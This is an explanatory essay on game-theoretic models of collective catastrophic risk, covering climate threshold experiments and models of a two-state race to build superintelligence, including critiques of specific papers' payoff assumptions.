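In some collective action problems, defection may bring a disaster on everyone, including the defector. This risk is a penalty that nobody has to impose, unlike the trade restrictions that the members of the Montreal Protocol had to impose themselves. Overfishing can wipe out a fish stock, and overuse of an antibiotic can make a disease resistant to it. However bad the disaster would be, it doesn't make cooperation dominant if it is equally likely whatever a player does, because that player then has no reason to hold back.

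### The risk that one more defection adds

Suppose a catastrophe would cost each player L on top of the ordinary payoffs. It cannot happen if both players cooperate. Its probability is p₁ if one player defects and p₂ if both do. On average, T and S then fall by p₁L, P falls by p₂L, and R stays the same, so

new greed = (T − p₁L) − R = greed − p₁L

new fear = (P − p₂L) − (S − p₁L) = fear − (p₂ − p₁)L

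Cooperating is better against a cooperator when p₁L exceeds greed, and better against a defector only when (p₂ − p₁)L exceeds fear. The table applies these conditions to the standard example, with L = 20 and p₁ = 0.2.

| | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p₂ = 0.2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −4 | −2 | 1 | Stag hunt |
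| p₂ = 0.3 | 1 | 3 | −5 | −4 | −2 | −1 | Harmony game |

Against a defector, the risk that matters is the risk a player's own defection adds. When p₂ is 0.2, the second defection adds none. A player who expects the other to defect faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe either way, and still gains 1 by defecting. Increasing the loss L lowers P and S by the same amount, so the game remains a stag hunt however large L becomes. When p₂ is 0.3, the second defection adds 10 percentage points of risk, which lowers the player's payoff by 2 on average. This is more than the gain of 1, so cooperation is dominant.

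A larger loss makes the stag hunt easier to solve. With a loss of 20, a player should cooperate if they think the other is more than one-third likely to cooperate. With a loss of 100, a chance of just over 5 per cent is enough. But a player who is certain that the other will defect will still defect.

A second defection can add little risk even when each defection is very dangerous. Suppose each defector independently has a probability q of causing the catastrophe. The second defector then adds only q(1 − q) to the risk, because their defection matters only if the first has not already caused the catastrophe. If q is 0.2, the second defection adds 16 points of risk, and cooperation is dominant in the example. If q is 0.99, it adds about one point, an average loss of 0.2. A player then has less reason to cooperate once someone else has defected, and the game is a stag hunt.

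Large groups have a similar problem. If nine other players are defecting and q is 0.2, a tenth defector adds only 2.7 percentage points of risk. With a loss of 20, this lowers the defector's expected payoff by 0.54, less than the 1 gained by defecting. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, study games in which the risk falls as total contributions rise. They likewise find that the shape of the risk curve strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

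A danger that the players cannot influence lowers all four payoffs equally and does not affect greed or fear. In *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues tested such a danger in a large group that played once and found that it did not change how much people cooperated.

### Reaching a known threshold

Some disasters happen only if a group's total contribution falls below a threshold. If everyone else contributes their share, a single defection causes the disaster, so a large loss removes greed (the incentive to defect when others cooperate). If nobody else contributes, one player's share cannot prevent the disaster, so defecting adds no risk and fear (the incentive to defect when others defect) remains. A known threshold can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with many players, which is a coordination problem.

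*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which groups of six students played such a game. Each student started with €40 and contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, without talking to the others. If the group contributed at least €120 in total, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the condition. Ten groups played under each condition.

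| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each keeps if all contribute €20 | Each expects if nobody contributes | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Only the 90 per cent condition shows a clear failure to cooperate. At 50 per cent, reaching the target gained the groups nothing on average, although it spared them a gamble. At 10 per cent, they were better off missing it.

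Contributing was not dominant even at 90 per cent. A student would give up to €36 to fill a gap and save the group, because missing the target left only €4 on average. Filling the gap was therefore worthwhile only if the other five gave at least €84 between them. If they gave less, the best choice was to give nothing.

The students could also divide the cost in many ways. Four could give €30 each and two could give nothing, and the total would still be €120. Each of the four would keep €10, more than the €4 they could expect if they stopped giving, so this too is an equilibrium. As in the game of chicken, every student would like to be one of the two who give nothing, and a group can miss the target because too many members wait for others to pay.

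Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that the main reason half the groups failed was almost certainly that the students could not communicate. He thinks a treaty could easily solve the problem. Suppose six countries face the same choice, and one leaves a treaty under which each gives €20. The other five could then contribute €84 and leave the remaining €36 to the outsider. The outsider would keep only €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty, so no country would want to leave. The argument assumes that the five commit before the outsider chooses, and that the outsider contributes even though it expects to keep €4 whether or not it does. The five could give it a reason to contribute by adding a euro or two.

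Later experiments support Barrett's point about communication. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe one by Tavoni and colleagues. For the first three rounds, a computer made half of each group contribute the maximum and the other half contribute nothing. Once players could choose, those who had kept their money continued to give much less. Groups were far more likely to reach the target if members could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give. The richer players signalled in these announcements that they would make up the difference, and the poorer ones believed them. In another experiment, an interim target halfway through the game modestly improved the chance of reaching the final one.

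### When nobody knows where the threshold is

If a group knows the threshold, a tiny shortfall makes disaster certain. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range, the same shortfall raises the risk only slightly, and the saving from contributing less may outweigh the added risk. According to Barrett's theory, this uncertainty can restore the prisoner's dilemma.

His numerical example has 20 countries. Each unit of emissions that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, because it slows gradual climate change. A country that cuts q units pays q²/2. Acting alone, each country would cut one unit. Suppose there will be a catastrophe unless total cuts reach 600, or 30 per country. If the others all cut 30, a country that cuts only one unit saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in ordinary benefits, for a net gain of 420.5. It will therefore do its share only if the catastrophe would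 cost it more than that.

If the loss is above 50, the countries as a group are better off reaching the threshold. But for losses between 50 and 420.5, each country would do less than its share if the others did theirs. Barrett classes this as a prisoner's dilemma, even though everyone knows where the threshold is.

Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 450 and 750. The countries must then cut 750 units, or 37.5 each, to be certain of safety. A country that cuts one unit less than this saves about 37.5, gives up 1 in ordinary benefits and adds a risk of only 1 in 300. The loss must therefore exceed 36.5 × 300 = 10,950 for every country to cut its full share. If the range is 590 to 610, the loss must exceed only 29.5 × 20 = 590.

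Barrett's table gives a much higher figure for the narrower range, 8,703, and he concludes from it that even slight uncertainty is very damaging. But his equation for each country's best choice gives 590, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The equation implies that the width of the range matters a great deal, and that a little uncertainty may do little harm.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss should matter much less. A country that cares only about average results would treat an equal chance of losing 10 or 20 as a loss of 15, and falling short would still guarantee one of those losses.

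### How much uncertainty groups can tolerate

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, and could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Each student also received a separate €20 so that nobody would end up owing money. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding.

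In one condition, the students played a stag hunt in which they knew that the group needed 150 chips. Leaving aside the separate €20, each student ended with €12.50 if everyone gave 15 chips. A student who gave nothing while the others gave 15 ended with €2.75. But a student who spent €6 on 15 chips when nobody else contributed would get back only €0.75.

In another condition, the required number could be anything from 100 to 200. Within this range, each extra chip lowered the risk of losing €15 by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15. It also returned €0.05 to the student who bought it. The total of €0.20 made it worth buying a cheap chip but not an expensive one. If everyone bought all 20 chips, each student would end with €10, but a student who bought only the cheap ones while the others bought all 20 could expect €18.

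If nobody buys expensive chips, the group cannot contribute more than 100, so buying cheap ones does not reduce the risk either. Contributing nothing is therefore the only equilibrium. Barrett and Dannenberg call this game a prisoner's dilemma too, although contributing nothing is not strictly dominant, because cheap chips would be worth buying if others bought enough expensive ones to bring the total into the uncertain range.

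The theory also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the buyer's own return. If the range of possible thresholds is w chips wide, the chip lowers the risk by 1/w. It is worth buying as long as

15/w > 0.95,

which means that w must be below 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this line with 300 more students. The table combines the results of the two studies, with ten groups in each condition.

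| Chips needed | Loss per person | Groups that fully avoided the risk | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 | 155.5 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 | 153.5 |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 | 117.4 |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 | 112.9 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 | 77.2 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 | 79.9 |

As predicted, uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, and contributions fell sharply when the range for the required total widened from 10 chips to 20. The six groups that did not fully avoid the risk in the 145 to 155 condition still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of escaping the loss. They also had a harder problem than groups that needed exactly 150, because ten people cannot split 155 chips equally and some had to give 16 while others gave 15.

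A pledge is much better evidence of what people will do if keeping it is also in their interest. In both conditions with a known target, 98 per cent of students gave at least what they had pledged. The two groups that missed a known target each failed because one student gave much less than they had pledged. When students knew only that the target lay within a range of 10 chips, the share who gave at least what they had pledged fell to 80 per cent. It was 55 per cent with a range of 20, 46 per cent with 30, and 18 per cent with 100. With the range of 100, students proposed an average target of 166 chips but contributed fewer than half that number. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they used high proposals and pledges to encourage others to give.

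Contributions in the most uncertain conditions were still far above the zero that theory predicts. About a third of the students gave nothing, but slightly more students gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. These contributions rarely affected the result. Of the 20 groups that faced a range of 100 to 200, four reduced their chance of losing to between 80 and 93 per cent, and all four still lost.

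Hurlstone and colleagues studied what happens when uncertainty about the threshold shrinks during the game. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play Milinski's ten-round game in 40 groups of six, with pledges before rounds 1 and 6. In one condition the threshold was $120. In the others, players initially knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and a group that fell short would lose 90 per cent of its members' remaining money. Before round 6, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

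The wider warning did not help. The narrower one increased contributions and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably, perhaps because it left a small incentive to give too little. To be certain of safety, each player had to give $22 and keep $18. A player who gave $4 less while everyone else gave $22 would keep $18.70 on average. Players may also have lost confidence in one another during the first five rounds. If so, better measurements of dangerous thresholds may arrive too late, even if they would have helped at the start.

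### What larger reviews add

Each condition in these experiments had only about ten groups, so small differences between conditions mean little. *Institutions and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of six decades of research, is much larger, with 2,340 results and 229,528 participants. It covers prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in general, so it cannot confirm the findings about uncertain thresholds. But it supports the emphasis on communication, which, like rewards and punishments, increased cooperation more than most other features did. People also cooperated more when their interests conflicted less. Evidence that group size matters was inconsistent.

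*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a more closely related experiment, in which groups had to invest enough to prevent a loss. Messages about how players felt and what they expected improved results, even in groups from different cultures. The messages mainly helped cooperative players keep investing after the group had fallen behind, while free riders did not respond to them. This suggests communication works best where a few defectors cannot cause the disaster on their own.

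### Can small cash losses say anything about extinction?

Critics can reasonably doubt that we can learn much about avoiding extinction from Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. A student who loses €15 is only slightly poorer, and the students practised five times before playing for money, whereas nobody can practise avoiding extinction.

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 sources on climate games, including 67 studies of threshold games, and identifies seven ways the games differ from real climate problems. In most of the games, people give money, whereas many important climate decisions require people to refrain from something they enjoy. Threshold games usually have one all-or-nothing disaster, but real damage varies across time and place. More than half of the studies used only students. Two studies that compared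 people's behaviour in games with their donations to buy carbon credits found that the games may be a poor guide to the donations.

Evidence on how people respond to real danger is limited. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues linked higher risk within a game to stronger norms of cooperation. Vriens and colleagues (2024) compared behaviour in two long-term experiments before and after the arrival of Covid-19. They found little change in contributions, success in reaching the threshold or people's views of how much they should contribute.

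The theory depends only on the proportions between the payoffs, so the small sums in these experiments are less of a problem than they may seem. But extinction may be far worse, relative to the cost of preventing it, than any loss in the experiments, and that would help cooperation. If Barrett and Dannenberg's students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the widest threshold range at which full contributions were an equilibrium would have risen from 15.8 chips to 158. A range of 100 to 200 would then have been narrow enough. The experiments therefore do not show that an uncertain threshold would prevent cooperation against a much worse disaster.

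Barrett extends this reasoning to an extreme case raised by the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that the expected loss from a climate catastrophe could be infinite. If it were, and if every cut in emissions lowered the risk, each country would want to cut as much as it could whatever the others did. Cooperation would be the dominant strategy, and countries would not need to coordinate. Barrett himself assumes that losses are finite. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that Weitzman's assumption implies people place an infinite value on their own lives. Everyday behaviour contradicts this, since people accept small risks of death for modest gains.

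L is also the loss as the person choosing sees it. A leader who cares little about other people may count only their own death, and so might treat a disaster that kills billions as a much smaller loss. The probabilities are subjective too, so a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will set the added risk at zero, whatever scientists believe.

Losing to a rival may also seem catastrophic. If defeat lowers S to −100 in the standard example, fear rises to 101. If a second defection raises the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the shared loss must then exceed 1,010 for cooperation to be dominant, compared with 10 before. Anyone modelling a race that could end in catastrophe has to weigh these two dangers against each other.

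## A two-state race to superintelligence with a variable prize

In a race to build very powerful AI, a state that holds back could end up at a rival's mercy, and a state that hurries could lose control of its own system and harm everybody. Some researchers call this competition a prisoner's dilemma and others call it a stag hunt. Which game it is depends on a few assumptions about payoffs, and a recent model varies two of the most important ones.

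### Enmity and safety in an early model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes the race that most later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The term e, called enmity, measures how bad it is to lose.

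Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. With n teams and enmity e, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is halved, both teams choose full safety. With five teams at full enmity, the risk is 80 per cent.

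Surprisingly, the paper finds that information can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from one-half to two-thirds, because teams that find they are close cut more corners. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) attributes part of this to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. It finds that when luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that are far apart compete less.

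In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team at full enmity (e = 1) values both a disaster and a rival's victory at 0, so a disaster is no worse for it than losing.

### Letting a catastrophe be worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Their paper, a preprint from May 2026, concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI system that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant fields. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Four quantities describe their situation:

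- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- C is the cost of losing control. Both states get −C if the winner's AI escapes control, whoever built it, and C can be larger than 1.
- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, which includes computing power and research progress.
- σ is uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a given lead affects who wins.

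If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

For equal rivals, Δ is 0 and each has an even chance of winning. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so its AI never causes a catastrophe. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so its AI has a 15 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe if the state wins. But racing against a pausing rival improves a state's chances of winning as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. With σ at 0.1, a state that races alone against an equal rival wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82 per cent. If the rival races too, the chance returns to 50 per cent.

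With s₁ as a state's own safety level and s₂ as its rival's, the state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (chance of losing) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C].

Each bracket averages a safe result and a catastrophe. Only the winner's safety level counts, as in the earlier model.

Here, pausing is cooperation and racing is defection, so T is the payoff from racing while the rival pauses. For equal rivals with W = 1, the formula gives these values.

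| C | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.215 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.500 | −0.325 | −0.431 | −0.418 | 0.106 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.531 | 0.500 | −1.075 | −1.044 | −1.031 | −0.031 | Harmony game |

To find where one game becomes another, let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, s the safety level of a racing state and B = (1 − s)/σ. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

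C > [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1,

and the better reply to a rival that races if

C > [sW/(1 − s)] × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1.

Each state has its own q and therefore its own two thresholds, so there are four. For equal rivals, q is one-half for both, so they share the same two thresholds. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, these are roughly 2.59W − 1 and 9.86W − 1.

| Winner's advantage | Racing is dominant | Each state wants to match the other | Pausing is dominant |
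|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

The gap between the thresholds is wide because a second racer adds little risk. When one state races, the chance of catastrophe is 12.3 per cent (the racer's 82 per cent chance of winning multiplied by 15 per cent). When both race, it is 15 per cent. Joining a race already under way therefore adds only 2.7 percentage points, and a state will pause only if this added risk outweighs its fear of losing. Even at C = 10, pausing against a racing rival is better by only 0.03.

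The values of C are easier to judge as gambles. With W = 1, suppose a state could avoid certain defeat by accepting a gamble between safe victory and catastrophe. A state with C = 1.6 would accept if the chance of catastrophe were below about 38 per cent, and a state with C = 8.9 would accept only if it were below about 10 per cent. Pausing is thus dominant for a government that would rather lose outright than accept a greater than one-in-ten risk of catastrophe for everyone.

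Between the thresholds, a state's choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. At C = 2, it should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause. At C = 5, about 20 per cent is enough. Roussel and colleagues call this region Trust and expect diplomacy and signals of intent to decide the outcome there.

Reducing the prize lowers both thresholds. If W is below about 0.39, mutual pausing is an equilibrium even when C is 0. If W is below about 0.10, pausing is dominant at C = 0, so a small enough prize can have the same effect as a large catastrophe. Proposals to share the winner's gains aim to reduce the prize in this way. A catastrophe at C = 0 is still a loss, because it leaves the winner with 0 instead of 1.

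### When one state leads

A leader has less to gain from racing than a follower does, because it will probably win anyway. The table keeps W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Leader: racing dominant below | Leader: pausing dominant above | Follower: racing dominant below | Follower: pausing dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
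| 88% | never | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the 73 per cent case, if C is 2, the follower races whatever the leader does. The leader would pause if the follower did, but it can predict that the follower will race, so it races too. If C is 6, the leader pauses whatever the follower does. The follower still wants to match the leader, so it pauses too. Mutual pausing is then the only equilibrium, although pausing is dominant only for the leader. Between equal rivals, C would have to exceed 8.9 to rule out a mutual race.

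When the leader's chance of winning is 88 per cent and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, a new outcome appears in which the leader pauses and the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. If the leader pauses, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader could raise its own chance by racing too, but it is already more likely than not to win, and racing would add to the risk of catastrophe. With these settings, Subversion becomes possible and the Trust region disappears once the leader's chance passes 79 per cent.

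A moderate lead can make a race harder to avoid, because the follower's temptation grows faster than the leader's restraint can offset it. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, mutual racing is the only equilibrium for C up to 1.6 when the states are evenly matched, but for C up to about 3.1 when the leader's chance is 79 per cent. This complicates their claim that the temptation to cut corners peaks when neither state leads.

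### How much the thresholds depend on the settings

The boundaries move a long way when the settings change. In this table, the rivals are again equal and W is 1.

| Setting | Racing dominant below | Pausing dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 15%, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Risk 15%, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk 15%, σ = 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |
| Risk 5%, with a smaller gain in speed | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Risk 30%, with a larger gain in speed | 0.6 | 21 |
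| Risk 5%, with the original gain in speed | 6.8 | 32 |
| Risk 30%, with the original gain in speed | 0.3 | 3.1 |

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI at all. In their equations, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck determines the winner. When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a state less of an advantage, and both thresholds fall. Emery and colleagues similarly find in their own model that races decided by small leads are more dangerous under most conditions.

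The assumed 15 per cent risk sets both the chance of catastrophe and, through B, how much faster a racing state moves. Doubling the risk to 30 per cent raises the upper threshold from 8.9 to 21, because a state that paused while its rival raced would fall much further behind. If the gain in speed stayed the same, the extra risk would lower that threshold to 3.1. There is no reason to expect risk and speed to rise together in exactly this way, because a real laboratory might save a lot of time by skipping a test that rarely finds anything, or very little by skipping an important one.

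The paper derives the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. It reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. These estimates cover the whole transition to advanced AI, but the figure in the model should be the risk that racing adds compared with pausing. The model sets the risk from pausing at zero.

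Governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose two equal rivals both have C = 3 and agree about the gain in speed, but one believes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk and the other believes 5 per cent. The worried state would pause if its rival did. But racing is dominant for the sceptical state until C reaches 6.8, so it races, and the worried state then races too. If only the worried state is persuaded that a catastrophe would be worse, it keeps racing until its C passes 8.9, and then it pauses while the other keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact that both states share, and list differing beliefs as future work.

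They do argue that governments' perception of C is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the statements they cite and campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.) The evidence shows growing concern, but C is a ratio that compares how bad a catastrophe would be with the value of winning safely. A government that becomes more impressed by what AI can do may raise its estimate of both, which could leave C unchanged.

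### A pause that somebody still wins

The paper calls its cooperative choice a moratorium, but if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk, and the other still loses. At W = 1, each state has an even chance of getting 1 or 0, so R is 0.5. The moratorium is closer to a slow and careful race than to the prohibition discussed in the paper's introduction.

The difference matters most when only one state pauses. In the model, pausing alone lowers the risk of catastrophe only because the pausing state still has an 18 per cent chance of beating its racing rival, in which case the world is safe.

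Suppose instead that a state under a moratorium stops altogether and cannot win. If the other state races, it is certain to build ASI, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent whether one state races or both do. Joining the race therefore adds no risk, and at W = 1 it raises a state's payoff by 0.425 whatever the value of C. If a mutual moratorium is worth 0.5 to each state, neither gains by breaking it once C exceeds 2.3, but pausing never becomes dominant.

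Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state wins. Cooperation becomes the dominant strategy much more easily if the loser finishes its AI anyway. Two racing states then create two separate chances of catastrophe, for a total risk of 27.75 per cent if each chance is 15 per cent. If only one state races, the risk is 15 per cent whether it finishes first or second.

| Assumption | Racing dominant below | Pausing dominant above |
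|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's AI matters, and a pausing state can still win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Only the winner's AI matters, and a pausing state has stopped | 2.3 | never |
| Either racing state's AI can cause a catastrophe | 1.3 | 1.6 |

In the last row, a state that joins a race adds 12.75 percentage points of risk, nearly five times as much as in the original model, and the range in which trust matters almost disappears.

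Emery and colleagues seem to find the reverse, that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters. Their model makes overall safety a weighted average of the states' safety levels, so giving the loser more weight gives the winner less, and each state is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. The loser is also more likely to be a weaker state that has cut corners to catch up. In the calculation above, by contrast, the loser's AI adds a danger without reducing the danger from the winner's. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a first superintelligence could prevent a dangerous second one.

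### Whether racing alone would pay

Most researchers who call the race a prisoner's dilemma assume that a state which races while its rival holds back comes out ahead, so that greed is positive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds this into its payoff, which is a state's own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety measures slow a state down, so they always lower its payoff. The paper treats strategic defeat as immediate and the danger from misaligned AI, which would pursue goals its makers did not intend, as a future problem. Because the payoff has no term for catastrophe, even certain extinction would not deter a state from racing.

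Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more conditional result than their title suggests. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thought in most or all economic and military work. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A, the second gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one-half. In the terms used for the earlier games,

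greed = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

fear = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone then gains 2.4 before subtracting the shared cost, c. If c is less than 2.4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 5, each country prefers to stay at the baseline if it thinks the other is more than 48 per cent likely to do the same. The report calls the second case a coordination game and says that it makes international cooperation more stable.

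The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has the opposite title but much the same structure. It is a response to the common argument that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button". In its model, nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence, and a state that builds it alone either wins or destroys both states. If destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is a mistake when the chance of destruction is above 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The post and the RAND report therefore differ mainly on the likely size of the shared loss.

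In this model, how bad it is to lose doesn't affect which of the two games the states are in, because nobody loses if nobody builds. It does affect how much they must trust each other. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and destruction, which has a 20 per cent chance, is worth −9. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to hold back. If losing is worth −5 instead, the threshold rises to 71 per cent.

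Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is this same game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the premise behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they say, a rival might attack before a state could finish its project, and the state would be in danger if it lost control of so powerful a system. Even success would give a few people enough power to overthrow a democracy at home. These three dangers reduce a state's payoff from racing while its rival holds back.

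They also assume that states care above all about survival, an approach known as defensive realism. Such a state wants superintelligence only to stop a rival from getting it first, so a modest risk is enough to deter it if it believes the rival will hold back. Deterring a government that valued world domination for its own sake would take a much larger risk. Whether greed is positive may therefore depend as much on what a government wants as on how dangerous the technology is.

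Their example shows how much the United States can need to trust China before it holds back. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it regards that result as equally bad whether or not China keeps control. It therefore builds. Given its own 10 per cent risk, it would hold back only if it thought the chance that China would build was below 10 per cent.

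The paper's illustrative payoff table contains an error that changes the game. It gives each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the table gives 2 to the cooperator and 0 to the defector. Cooperation would then be dominant, so neither state would need to trust the other. Swapping the 2 and the 0 produces the stag hunt that the paper describes.

Defection instead means sabotage in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but each state's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse,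 misalignment and the spread of AGI to other actors.

### Whether stopping helps when the rival races

Even if no state would race alone, each may still race because it expects the other to. The sharpest statement of this view comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of attacking, D the damage from a nuclear war and π the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. A first strike pays only if V exceeds

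[I + (1 − π)D] / π.

With I = 1 and π = 0.5, the prize must exceed 12 if D is 10, and 102 if D is 100. A more destructive war is a stronger deterrent because a state can avoid the war by waiting.

The paper assumes that a state in the AI race doesn't reduce the chance of disaster by waiting. The harm from a disaster is then the same for the leader and the follower, so the prospect of disaster, however terrible, doesn't make a state less willing to deploy its AI.

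This result follows if somebody will deploy a dangerous system anyway. It does not apply to a state whose rival would also wait, because then its restraint prevents the disaster. The RAND report and the blog post include both cases, so a large shared loss produces a stag hunt in their models, as it did in the catastrophe games where a second defection added no risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

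Roussel and colleagues get a harmony game because they assume that, although the extra risk in their model is small. A state that rejects their assumption could accept all their figures for the danger and still refuse to pause first.

### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote one of the best-known arguments for racing, expects superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this corresponds to a W of about 1.

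In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the prize is probably smaller. A lead in AI might bring dominance only if it is large, and a large lead would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the leader's model, train their own systems on its answers, sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles. Military strength may also continue to depend on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, might still create a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make it more likely that no human government remained in control.

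They show the effect of their arguments by changing one payoff at a time, and warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Step in the argument | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race as its supporters see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Winning brings less advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

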